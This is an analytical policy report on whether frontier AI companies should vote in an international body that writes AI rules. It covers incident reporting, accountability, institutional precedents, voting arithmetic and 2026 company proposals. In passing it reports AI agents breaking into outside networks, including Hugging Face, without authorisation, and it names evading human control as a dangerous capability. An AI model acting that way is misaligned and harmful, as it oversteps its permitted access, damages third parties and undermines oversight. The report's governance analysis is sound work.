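# Should Frontier AI Developers Sit Inside an International Body That Writes AI Rules?

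## The question and the terms it uses

This report asks whether frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, should be part of an international body that writes the rules they must follow. Suppose such a body drafts a rule on reporting AI incidents, such as an AI system breaking into an outside computer network during a test. The question is whether the companies that would have to file the reports should have a vote on the rule.

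A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and deploys AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A rule-making body is an organisation that adopts norms, legally binding or not, and expects others to follow them. A seat is any defined role in such a body, whether it carries a vote or only a right to observe, advise, draft or fund.

The question became practical in September 2026. That month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Days later, the leaders of some twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The call asked UN member states to explore a new international institution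 that could set standards.

Incident reporting is a realistic example, because governments and companies both say they want more of it. The leaders' call includes shared reporting of serious safety incidents. In November a group of governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, in which they recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents. Somebody still has to write down what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it, to whom, and who else may read the report.

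The wording of a rule can determine which incidents it covers, as California has found. The state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply when OpenAI's AI agents hacked outside systems in the summer of 2026. On 18 September the governor told state agencies to draw up recommendations on matters including expanded incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Developers have no vote in the California legislature, so denying companies a vote does not guarantee a wide definition. But there is also little reason to think that a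 company with a vote would have asked for a wider one.

### Why developers are hard to place

The word "frontier" took on its policy meaning in 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The paper defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples included designing chemical weapons and evading human control.

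Lawmakers needed a definition of "frontier developer" that was easier to measure. California's SB 53 applies to entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model using a large amount of computing power, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Developers that make less than $500 million have a lighter transparency duty. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or their uses. An international body that gives seats to developers would have to draw a similar line to decide which companies are eligible.

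Companies past the line differ from most regulated firms in how much they alone know. A developer runs a new model internally before outsiders see it, keeps the logs, and is usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong. A drafter who has never seen such logs may well write a definition of "incident" that includes trivial faults and leaves out serious ones.

Developers also control the systems. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview publicly but gave access to around 40 technology firms and selected institutions. A commentary in UN Today objected that a private company had made this choice with no government mandate or international oversight. Governments can intervene. US officials improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But day to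 day, the company decides whether to train, test, release or withdraw a model. The people best placed to say what a workable incident rule would contain therefore tend to work for the firms it would constrain.

### How an international rule reaches a company

An international body can rarely give an order to a company. A treaty binds the states that join it, and companies must follow the laws of the countries where they operate. For a rule on incident reporting, the body would normally adopt the rule, member states would write it into their own law, a national authority would collect the reports, and a regulator or court in that country would penalise a company that fails to report.

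SB 53 is an example of the last stages. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way to report critical safety incidents and creates civil penalties for violations, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. None of these laws implements a rule from an international body, but a country that had joined one could implement its rule through a similar law.

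Civil aviation is already regulated in stages. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and monitors whether states have adopted matching regulations, and the states regulate the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, which are applied to banks in the same way. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out that such bodies have some influence even over reluctant states. Many states that are not full members of the FATF adopt its standards because they see an advantage in it, and states refuse entry to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. For AI, Ho and colleagues suggest that states could restrict imports from countries that a governance body has not certified.

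For AI, the weak point in this chain is the home state. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, and neither the United States nor China had signed the September call when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A treaty without them would not bind the governments with the most direct power over the companies. Other governments can partly get round this by regulating any company that sells into their market, wherever it is based. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by a legal research institute, treats this as a distinct approach to global AI governance. The European Union is the best-known example. It is also the main exception to the rule that international bodies cannot bind firms, because its member states have given it the power to legislate and its AI Act applies to companies directly.

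A technical standard, by contrast, binds nobody when it is published. It is an agreed specification or method, such as a common scale for grading the severity of AI incidents, and it becomes binding when a legislature refers to it in a statute or a customer writes it into a contract. The signatories of the Paris Declaration rely on this mechanism when they commit to comply with "safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". A company with a seat and a vote on a voluntary standard may therefore be voting on the content of a future law.

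A company can also make promises directly to governments, without a treaty or statute. In the Paris Declaration, developers commit to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models and to have mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control. The text contains no penalty for a signatory that does neither, and it places no duty on companies that do not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google and Meta did not sign. LawAI considers soft norms in general less precise and harder to enforce than law, but holds that they can still carry force and win adoption.

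### Two questions about accountability

Supporters and opponents of including developers in the body both appeal to accountability, which Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, called one of "those golden concepts that no one can be against". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens sought to make the term precise enough to check against facts by defining it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Researchers who study accountability for algorithms still draw widely on this definition, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

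In the incident rule, the developer is the actor. It must tell a particular forum, which might be the international body or a national authority, what its system did and why the company acted as it did. The forum must be able to ask further questions, reach a verdict, and expose the company to possible adverse consequences.

Bovens considered whether that last element belongs in the definition, since some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. He concluded that it does, because the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from volunteering information. The forum does not have to impose them. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so as to include bad publicity, a veto, or the work of an ombudsman who has no formal power to punish. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament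 then puts pressure on the minister. An international AI body will probably have no power to fine anyone, but on Bovens's definition it could still hold developers to account, provided that national regulators were able and willing to act on its findings.

The definition also excludes transparency and participation, which people often call accountability. A company that publishes a safety report does not thereby face scrutiny from any specific forum. Participation is excluded because it comes before a decision, while accountability in Bovens's narrow sense comes after it. Bovens was writing about the European Union, and he criticised the European Commission for tending to blur accountability with involving more stakeholders in policy-making.

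By this definition, a vote on the incident rule is participation, and having one does not determine whether a company is answerable. Bovens acknowledged that the line between participation and accountability is thin in practice. Members of parliament may question ministers about the positions they took in European councils, and interest groups may have to explain to their own members what they said in a negotiation. A developer might likewise have to account for how it voted, though it is far from clear to whom. Shareholders and people harmed by an incident would ask it different questions.

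People debating seats tend to confuse two kinds of accountability. The first is developers' accountability to the body, which includes whether a company such as OpenAI must explain an incident to it and whether the company can face consequences if the explanation is poor. The second is the body's accountability to the public. If the body defines "incident" narrowly, for example, must it give reasons to parliaments or courts, and can anyone overturn the rule or replace the officials who wrote it? A body could have either kind of accountability without the other, so it could be strict with companies even if citizens had no control over it.

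Giving developers a vote bears on both questions. If the members who vote on rules also judge breaches, the companies join the forum that judges them. Some of the people who make decisions for the public will also be people whom only a company can dismiss. One risk that critics of such a vote have in mind is regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

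### The institutions that already exist

Several organisations already do parts of this work. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has its AI Principles and a policy observatory. The G7 has the Hiroshima process, with a reporting framework for developers. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, that framework was updated in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at their summit afterwards did not mention the process, although the leaders discussed incident sharing. Committees of the standards organisations ISO and IEC write technical standards for AI. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found that such efforts came with little implementation support, oversight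 or certification. The UN convenes a dialogue on AI governance. None of these can order a developer to report an incident. A government can act on what its own institute finds, but the binding force then comes from national law.

Much of the debate about what to add goes back to the paper by Ho and colleagues. Its eleven authors were mostly academics and staff of Google DeepMind, with one from OpenAI, so people from frontier developers helped to frame the discussion from an early stage. They described four institutions that might fill the gaps:

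- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks, on the pattern of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards, help states to implement them and possibly monitor compliance, with ICAO, the FATF and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI, comparable to the vaccine alliance Gavi;
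- an AI Safety Project, which would gather leading researchers to work on safety, somewhat as the laboratory CERN does for physics.

Companies would matter to all four institutions. The AI Safety Project, for instance, could struggle to get enough access to developers' models. But the Governance Organization would write any incident rule, and Ho and colleagues were noncommittal about its membership, describing it as "intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder". They thought it might monitor compliance independently or together with industry groups. Broad membership would bring in more perspectives but slow the work down, which is a serious drawback when the technology moves faster than standards committees. They considered it unclear what procedures would make such an organisation both legitimate and effective.

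Many later proposals have followed without settling the matter. LawAI counted forty-nine for new AI institutions, sorted them into seven models, and warned that states often prefer to extend existing norms or adapt existing organisations. The questions it left open include whether a new institution should decide by consensus or by simple majority. If companies had votes, a single developer could block the incident rule under consensus but would need allies under simple majority.

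## Kinds of seat, from exclusion to a vote

A company can influence a rule on AI incidents when someone puts it on the agenda, when experts draft it, when members adopt or reject it, and when a regulator or the body itself enforces it. The company may have a large part in one stage and none in the next, so people who agree that developers should be "inside" may mean different things. The table sets out six arrangements, from excluding companies to letting them write the rules alone, with a real organisation as an example of each.

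| What the company is | Agenda | Draft | Adoption | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | No role | No role | No role | Must comply | WHO tobacco convention |
| Consulted | May suggest topics | Comments on other people's text | No role | Must comply | European Medicines Agency |
| Observing | Hears the discussion | Follows the drafting | Attends without a vote | Must comply | Observers at the International Council for Harmonisation (medicines) |
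| Drafting | Helps to choose topics | Supplies experts who write the text | No vote on the final text | Supports compliance; regulators enforce | Industry members of the same council |
| Voting alongside governments | Helps to choose topics | Negotiates the text | Votes | Helps to review compliance | International Labour Organization |
| Writing the rules alone | Decides | Writes the text | Decides | Polices fellow members | Open Secure AI Alliance |

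Consultation commits the rule-writers to very little, because officials can listen and change nothing. The European Medicines Agency, which opened in 1995, held quarterly meetings between its scientific committee and interested parties, as a former director recalls in ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021).

An observer learns more, because it hears which government objected to which clause and why. At the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), regulators and drug companies set technical standards for medicines. Industry associations can attend as observers but cannot vote or appoint experts to working groups, according to RAPS's *ICH looks to global expansion*. The international drug industry federation, a "standing observer", also cannot vote, but it may appoint experts.

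In the most extreme arrangement, companies run the whole process. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, proposed a scheme for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. Members would have to share information by set deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Linux Foundation, a lead member, then asked for public comments. Here the companies draft the rules and governments can comment like anyone else, the reverse of the usual consultation. Frontier developers also have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. *Our purpose* sets out the Forum's plan for its founding companies to settle its charter, governance and funding. A government can supervise an industry body, as the US securities regulator supervises FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Without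 a supervisor or a statute, the rules apply only to companies that choose to join.

### Keeping an industry out

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is the clearest case of exclusion. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the tobacco industry when setting and carrying out those policies. In 2008 the treaty's parties agreed by consensus on guidelines that explain this duty, according to ASH's *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3 Toolkit*.

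WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and those of public health policy. Under the guidelines, governments should apply the measures in every branch that can affect tobacco policy, including finance and trade ministries as well as health ministries. The measures also cover organisations and individuals that work to further the industry's interests, so a tobacco company cannot avoid them by sending a sympathetic research institute instead. Governments should not include tobacco company employees in their delegations to the treaty's meetings, and WHO strongly urges them to go further than these measures.

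A tobacco company therefore has no legitimate part in the agenda, the draft or the vote, but it can still approach ministers at home. Assunta (2018), in *Good country practices in the implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3*, a report for the treaty's secretariat, found that many countries had made progress since 2008 but that many still called industry interference the biggest challenge to tobacco control. These findings come from governments' own reports and cannot show how much worse the interference would have been without Article 5.3. They suggest that an industry excluded from the meeting can still keep much of its influence over the governments that send the delegates.

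A similar article for AI would require developers to hand over logs when a regulator demanded them and otherwise stay away from the people drafting the incident rule. It is doubtful that the justification for excluding tobacco companies applies to AI developers. Tobacco control aims to reduce tobacco use, so higher sales set the policy back. An incident rule aims to make AI safer while people keep using it, and developers partly share that aim because their customers do not want AI agents that break into other people's networks. Developers still have a conflict of interest over cost, disclosure and blame. It may be severe, but a case for exclusion would have to show that no milder arrangement could contain it.

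### Drafting without adopting

Regulators and drug companies founded the ICH together in 1990. *Introduction to ICH* describes a six-party steering committee, with one regulator and one industry association each from Europe, Japan and the United States. Individual manufacturers had no seats, but they had a reason to take part because different national requirements had forced them to repeat studies for each market.

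Some of the ICH's work closely resembles a rule for reporting AI incidents. It produced guidelines on reporting adverse drug reactions and a common medical dictionary, MedDRA, which companies and regulators use to code those reactions. The ICH says the dictionary has users in more than 6,000 organisations. Drug companies belonged to the body that set the vocabulary they use to report harm from their own products. A former Canadian regulator credits these guidelines with letting people share reports quickly across the world. But she had represented her agency at the ICH, and her view appears in an anniversary publication that consists largely of such testimony from participants. The publication is better evidence of how the ICH works than of whether industry's presence made the guidelines stricter or weaker.

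The equal partnership did not last. In 2012 the steering committee agreed to give regulators the final say over guidelines, because regulators are ultimately responsible for protecting public health. In October 2015 the members turned the informal conference into an association under Swiss law, headed by an assembly of all members. The assembly's chair, Lindström-Gommers (2016), listed the aims of the change in a presentation, *ICH Reform*. They were to separate the regulators' decision-making role further from that of the industry they regulate, make the ICH less dependent on industry money, make it more open, and bring in more countries.

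A guideline now passes through five steps:

1. A working group, with experts from regulators and industry, writes a technical document, and its topic leads sign it off.
2. All members, industry included, should reach consensus on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. Regulators consult the public in their own countries, and the working group goes through the comments.
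4. The regulators alone adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home.

If the regulators cannot agree on whether to adopt a guideline, they vote without the industry members, who can still vote on other matters, such as admitting new members. European Pharmaceutical Review reported that the regulators recently adopted M14, a guideline on safety studies that use real-world data, in this way.

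Industry lost its say in the last step but kept much of its influence over the earlier ones. The management committee recommends which topics the ICH should take up, and under the rules that Lindström-Gommers described, it can include up to nine regulators and five industry associations. Industry experts still sit in the working groups for guidelines that affect their members. The step 2 consensus also gives an association a chance to hold out for changes before the text becomes public. By the time regulators vote at step 4, industry has helped to write the document and accepted it.

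The reform does not seem to have deterred members. The ICH grew from 8 members and 2 observers when it became an association to 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). The founding industry associations stayed after losing the final say, so AI developers might also accept a seat without a vote on the final text. But drug companies had a strong incentive to stay, because one set of studies could now serve many markets. An AI incident rule would save developers money only if it replaced several national reporting duties.

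### Companies as members, treaties for states

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) gives companies a larger role in some of its rules and no vote on others. Founded in 1865 and now a UN agency, it has 194 member states, more than 800 companies and other organisations, and over 150 academic members. ITU (2022) describes it as the only UN agency open to private-sector members, and AI platforms are now among them. A company can join only if its home country's telecommunications authority approves the application. If an AI body had the same rule, the US and Chinese governments would decide whether most of the leading AI developers could take part.

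Only states vote on the ITU's treaties, which include the regulations on radio frequencies. The treaties bind the states, which must impose them on the operators they license. The conference that can amend the ITU's constitution last met in November 2026, when 158 states signed its final acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

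Companies have a larger role in setting the ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations. A company that joins one of the ITU's three sectors may provide the chair of a meeting and take part in adopting that sector's standards. ITU (2023) describes the usual procedure in a working document, and the rules published in ITU (2024) left it unchanged. The procedure begins when a study group of states and companies agrees that a text is mature. For the next four weeks, any member, state or company, may object and give reasons. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the text becomes a standard without a meeting or a vote.

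If anyone objects, experts try to settle the point, and the text may return to the study group. The group tries to reach unopposed agreement. If it fails, the states present consult the companies present, and the text passes unless two or more states oppose it. A single company can therefore delay the text for weeks but cannot block it. Any state present can also declare that the text has policy or regulatory implications, which moves it to an older procedure reserved for such texts.

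An AI body built on these lines could let developers help adopt a common scale for grading incidents, while a treaty among states sets the duty to report them. But if the treaty made companies report everything above grade three, the people who define grade three would decide much of what the treaty requires. To prevent this, a government would have to notice the problem while the scale was still a draft and call it a regulatory matter.

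### A vote for employers and workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is unusual in giving private groups a vote on treaties. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's annual conference. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate may vote against the government of the same country. The government nominates the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations on each side. A new convention, as the ILO calls its treaties, needs two-thirds of the votes cast and binds only the countries that later ratify it.

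With 20 countries there would be 80 votes, and a convention would need 54 to pass if everyone voted. The 20 employers' delegates would need seven allies to block it, because the other 60 delegates could pass it without them. Governments would have 40 votes and would need 14 more from employers and workers to pass it.

The employers' vote comes with an equal vote for workers, the people whom many of the rules protect. An AI body that copied only the employers' vote would leave out the more important part of the design. To copy both, it would have to find somebody to hold the balancing vote, and people harmed by AI incidents have nothing like a trade union to choose their delegate.

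Employers and workers also sit on the conference committee that examines how countries apply the conventions they have ratified. The committee questions governments about their laws and does not rule on cases against individual firms, so employers there do not judge their own companies.

### Counting votes for developers

The ILO and the ICH both seat associations that represent a whole industry. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed going further for AI by giving individual companies full votes. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the auspices of the G20, the group of major economies, without a treaty. Members would agree on standards, national regulators would implement them, and members would review one another's regulators. The founding states would be the G20 states plus any other state where a company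 above a certain threshold of computing power has its headquarters. Companies above that threshold would be full voting members because, SCSP reasons, the private sector drives the technology. Academics and civil society would advise.

To keep governments dominant, SCSP would give states twice as many votes in total as companies. Each state's votes would be proportional to the number of qualifying companies it hosts, with a minimum of one vote. Governments would also pay most of the budget to avoid the appearance of capture by corporate funders.

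Developers with less than a quarter of the votes can still change how many governments a rule needs. In a body of 20 states and 6 developers where every member casts one vote and a simple majority decides, a rule needs 14 of the 26 votes. If all the developers support a rule, it needs only 8 states (40%) and can pass even though the other 12 oppose it. If they all oppose it, it needs 14 states (70%), so 7 opposing states are enough to block it.

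If 20 states had one vote each, SCSP's weighting would increase this influence. The developers would share 10 votes, a third of the total, instead of the 23% they would have with one vote each. SCSP does not specify the majority needed, but under a simple majority the developers could pass a rule with the support of 6 states and block one with 5. With 20 states, a fixed share of one third would restrain the developers only if there were more than 10 of them.

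The extra votes for home states have the same effect. Suppose one country hosts four of the six developers and another hosts two, and each home state gets one vote per developer it hosts. The home states then have 4 and 2 votes, the other 18 states have one each, and the developers share 12. A rule needs 19 of the 36 votes. Together, the developers and the two home states have 18, enough to block any rule but one too few to pass one. The other 18 governments could all agree on a wide definition of "incident" and still fail to adopt it.

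A double majority counts the two groups separately, so a rule would need 11 of the 20 states and 4 of the 6 developers. Developers could no longer help a minority of states outvote the majority, but any 3 developers could block a rule, even one that all 20 states and the other 3 developers supported.

| Voting rule | Needed to pass | States that 6 united developers need to pass a rule | States that they need to block one |
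|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 14 of 26 votes | 8 | 7 |
| SCSP ratio, equal votes for states | 16 of 30 votes | 6 | 5 |
| SCSP ratio, extra votes for home states | 19 of 36 votes | The 2 home states and 1 other | The 2 home states |
| Double majority | 11 of 20 states and 4 of 6 developers | 11 | None; 3 developers are enough |

These figures assume that developers vote together, but they may not. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Declaration, which other developers signed. A split would weaken developers considerably under the first three voting rules. It would matter less under a double majority, where half of them can block an AI rule even if the others support it.

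Governments alone could hold a veto. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggested this for basic ethical standards, in a treaty organisation with major companies among its members. A body could get part of the same effect by requiring a majority of the states as well as 14 of the 26 votes. The developers would then need the support of at least 11 governments to pass a rule and at least seven to block one.

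## What developers and governments have proposed

In published accounts of the main 2026 proposals, no frontier developer asks outright for a vote in an international body. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for common standards several times between May and November, and a group of governments proposed a plan in September. Most of these proposals specify which country should lead but are vague about who would vote. They also differ on whether the standards would be mandatory and whether China would take part, which both affect how much a seat would be worth.

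### The companies' offer at Evian

In May OpenAI backed a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, the body would bring leading governments together to develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The article mentions no seat for developers and no penalty for breaking a rule. Supporters argued that China's membership would keep the two countries talking about AI safety even when relations were bad.

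On 17 June, the last day of their summit at Evian in France, G7 leaders had a closed-door lunch with the heads of the three companies and about a dozen other technology executives. According to an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the leaders that countries should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and should exclude China. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with "the international democratic community".

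OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. He also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The warning is consistent with a body in which governments make the decisions, but it does not specify who would draft the texts they decide on. At the International Council for Harmonisation, drug companies help draft guidelines, and regulators have the final say.

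PYMNTS likened the coalition to a NATO for AI, because its members would be allies protecting themselves against rivals. Chinese developers would have neither a seat nor a duty to report incidents. American leadership was also awkward for some allies. Days earlier, Washington had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful models, which added to European and Canadian worries about depending on American technology. But Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead on standards, according to CNBC's sources.

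Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thought the G7 should accept the offer on two conditions. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argued that governments and civil society must take part in setting the standards alongside the companies, and that the result must be enforceable. He regarded the companies' wish for uniform rules as legitimate but self-serving, since differing national rules would break up their market. (Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.)

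Wheeler's first condition depends on the difference between technical and behavioural standards. Technical standards describe how things work. AI companies already write some together, such as the protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Behavioural standards set out how a company must treat other people, for example by giving application developers fair access to its models or submitting to audits of its conduct. Wheeler accepted that industry usually controls technical standards, but he wanted governments to oversee the whole process for behavioural standards, with industry and civil society taking part. In a rule on reporting incidents, the format of a report would be a technical matter and the deadline for filing it would be a behavioural one.

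For the second condition he cited the Financial Action Task Force, which can in effect cut a country off from financial markets by blacklisting it, and the Basel Committee, whose capital requirements national regulators impose on banks. Central bankers founded the Basel Committee in 1974. He mistakenly wrote that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis, which was when the committee issued its third set of rules, Basel III. The error does not weaken his point about enforcement, since both bodies show that standards can acquire force without a treaty. But their members are public authorities, not banks, so they do not show that this would work with the regulated companies as members.

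### OpenAI's proposals in July and September

Altman set out his forum more fully in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He wanted it to include government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The "others" could perhaps include developers, but he said the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely, which suggests he saw the companies mainly as the ones to be governed.

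The forum would also make AI technology available to the countries and companies that took part and followed its rules. Anyone who broke the rules could lose access. That threat would work best on countries and businesses that depend on someone else's models. It would be much weaker against OpenAI, which needs nobody's permission to use its own. Because the forum would own no models, it could cut off access only if developers agreed to do so or a government ordered them to.

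Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents. The nuclear agency began work in 1957 and continued while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals, so it is a precedent for including a rival. SiliconANGLE does not report him saying whether China should join. It does raise the practical difficulty that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train their models.

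On 21 September, two days before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council, OpenAI published a more detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It proposed technical standards that would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). Each government would decide whether and how to put the standards into its own law.

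The standards would cover three subjects:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors, and how much research AI already does on its own inside a company;
- how humans should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger an immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

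The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and through national industry bodies. It would build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya but not China. OpenAI said the process should consult developers of open and closed models as well as independent experts and academics, and not favour particular companies or countries.

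Besides being consulted, developers could help draft the standards by belonging to the national industry bodies that help to set them. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was already developing its own framework for reporting incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against human intent or crosses established boundaries. He hoped the framework would inform federal reporting requirements.

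Lehane's proposal on notification is broader in one respect than California's law, which covers some categories of incident only if they result in harm. Under the proposal, a company would have to give affected parties prompt written notice if its models, during development or testing, bypassed another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accessed its protected systems, even if there were no sign of damage. This is some evidence that developers do not always want a narrow definition of an incident. However, OpenAI took this position after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it is harder to know what it would have proposed beforehand.

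The July and September texts differ most in what happens to a company that ignores a standard. It might lose access to technology under the July plan, but under the September plan it would face no consequences unless a government had written the standard into law. OpenAI may have weakened its proposal, or it may have always intended governments to enforce the standards. Lehane's post supports the second reading, because in it he asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. On that view, the binding rules would be national, and the international standards would keep them compatible.

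Under this arrangement, the people who write the standards would still decide a good deal. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI supported having federal law override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. If Congress copied an international definition of "incident" into such a law, a state like California could no longer require reports under a broader definition.

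Voluntary adoption suits some of OpenAI's aims better than others. A common severity scale is useful even if only some countries use it. But Lehane also wanted international agreement on when AI development should slow or stop, and a country that did not adopt that standard could let its companies overtake those that had stopped. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The problem would be greater for such limits, because every leading developer would need to respect them, including those in countries that took no part in writing them.

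### Anthropic's plan for a regulator that can say no

Amodei went further than Altman on enforcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for slower development. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues compared the essay and Anthropic's policy papers with the positions of four other companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (2026). They found that Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also wants countries to coordinate around a standards body that can control when releases slow down or pause.

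In this plan, the developer is mainly the party being examined. Anthropic proposed assigning outside assessors at random so a company could not choose a lenient one. The arrangement would fit Bovens's definition of accountability, because an agency can question the developer and impose a serious consequence. The plan does not specify how much developers would contribute to the standards the agency applies, but the agency would probably need their help to decide what counts as a significant risk.

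Amodei's view of China seems to have changed since Evian, or at least become more detailed. Pielemeier and colleagues report that he listed areas for possible coordination with China, including a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement. The treaty would be modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed limits on nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a government can keep a rival out of its chip trade and still negotiate limits with it. However, they imply a club of allies that shares technology and a separate agreement between adversaries that restrains it. Companies might sit in the club, but governments would almost certainly negotiate the agreement between themselves.

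In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training as well as releases. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

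Other companies want something different. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta rejects review before release and instead offers to give the US government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Meta's chief executive has not said whether or how countries should cooperate. In 2023, Microsoft proposed a new regulator to license the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. Whoever held a single industry seat, like those the drug associations hold at the International Council for Harmonisation, would therefore have to speak for companies that disagree about whether a government should be allowed to stop a release.

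### An industry regulator on the FINRA model

Google's preferred model comes from finance. In July Hassabis called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times reported that he expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing power.

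Google's policy paper proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google presents this as certification and does not give the government discretion to block a model. Established audit firms would inspect each company every year, focusing at first on whether it had followed its own stated process. Such an audit could catch a developer that broke its own incident policy, but it might pass one whose policy was weak.

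The precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Its members fund it, yet it is far from independent of the state. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, FINRA operates under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the supervision works at several points:

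1. Firms that deal in securities with the public must generally join, so they cannot escape the rules by resigning.
2. FINRA files its proposed rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them, and which can also amend rules already in force.
3. FINRA investigates members and can fine, suspend or expel them.
4. A member that disagrees with a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

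Brokers therefore answer to FINRA, and FINRA answers to a public agency.

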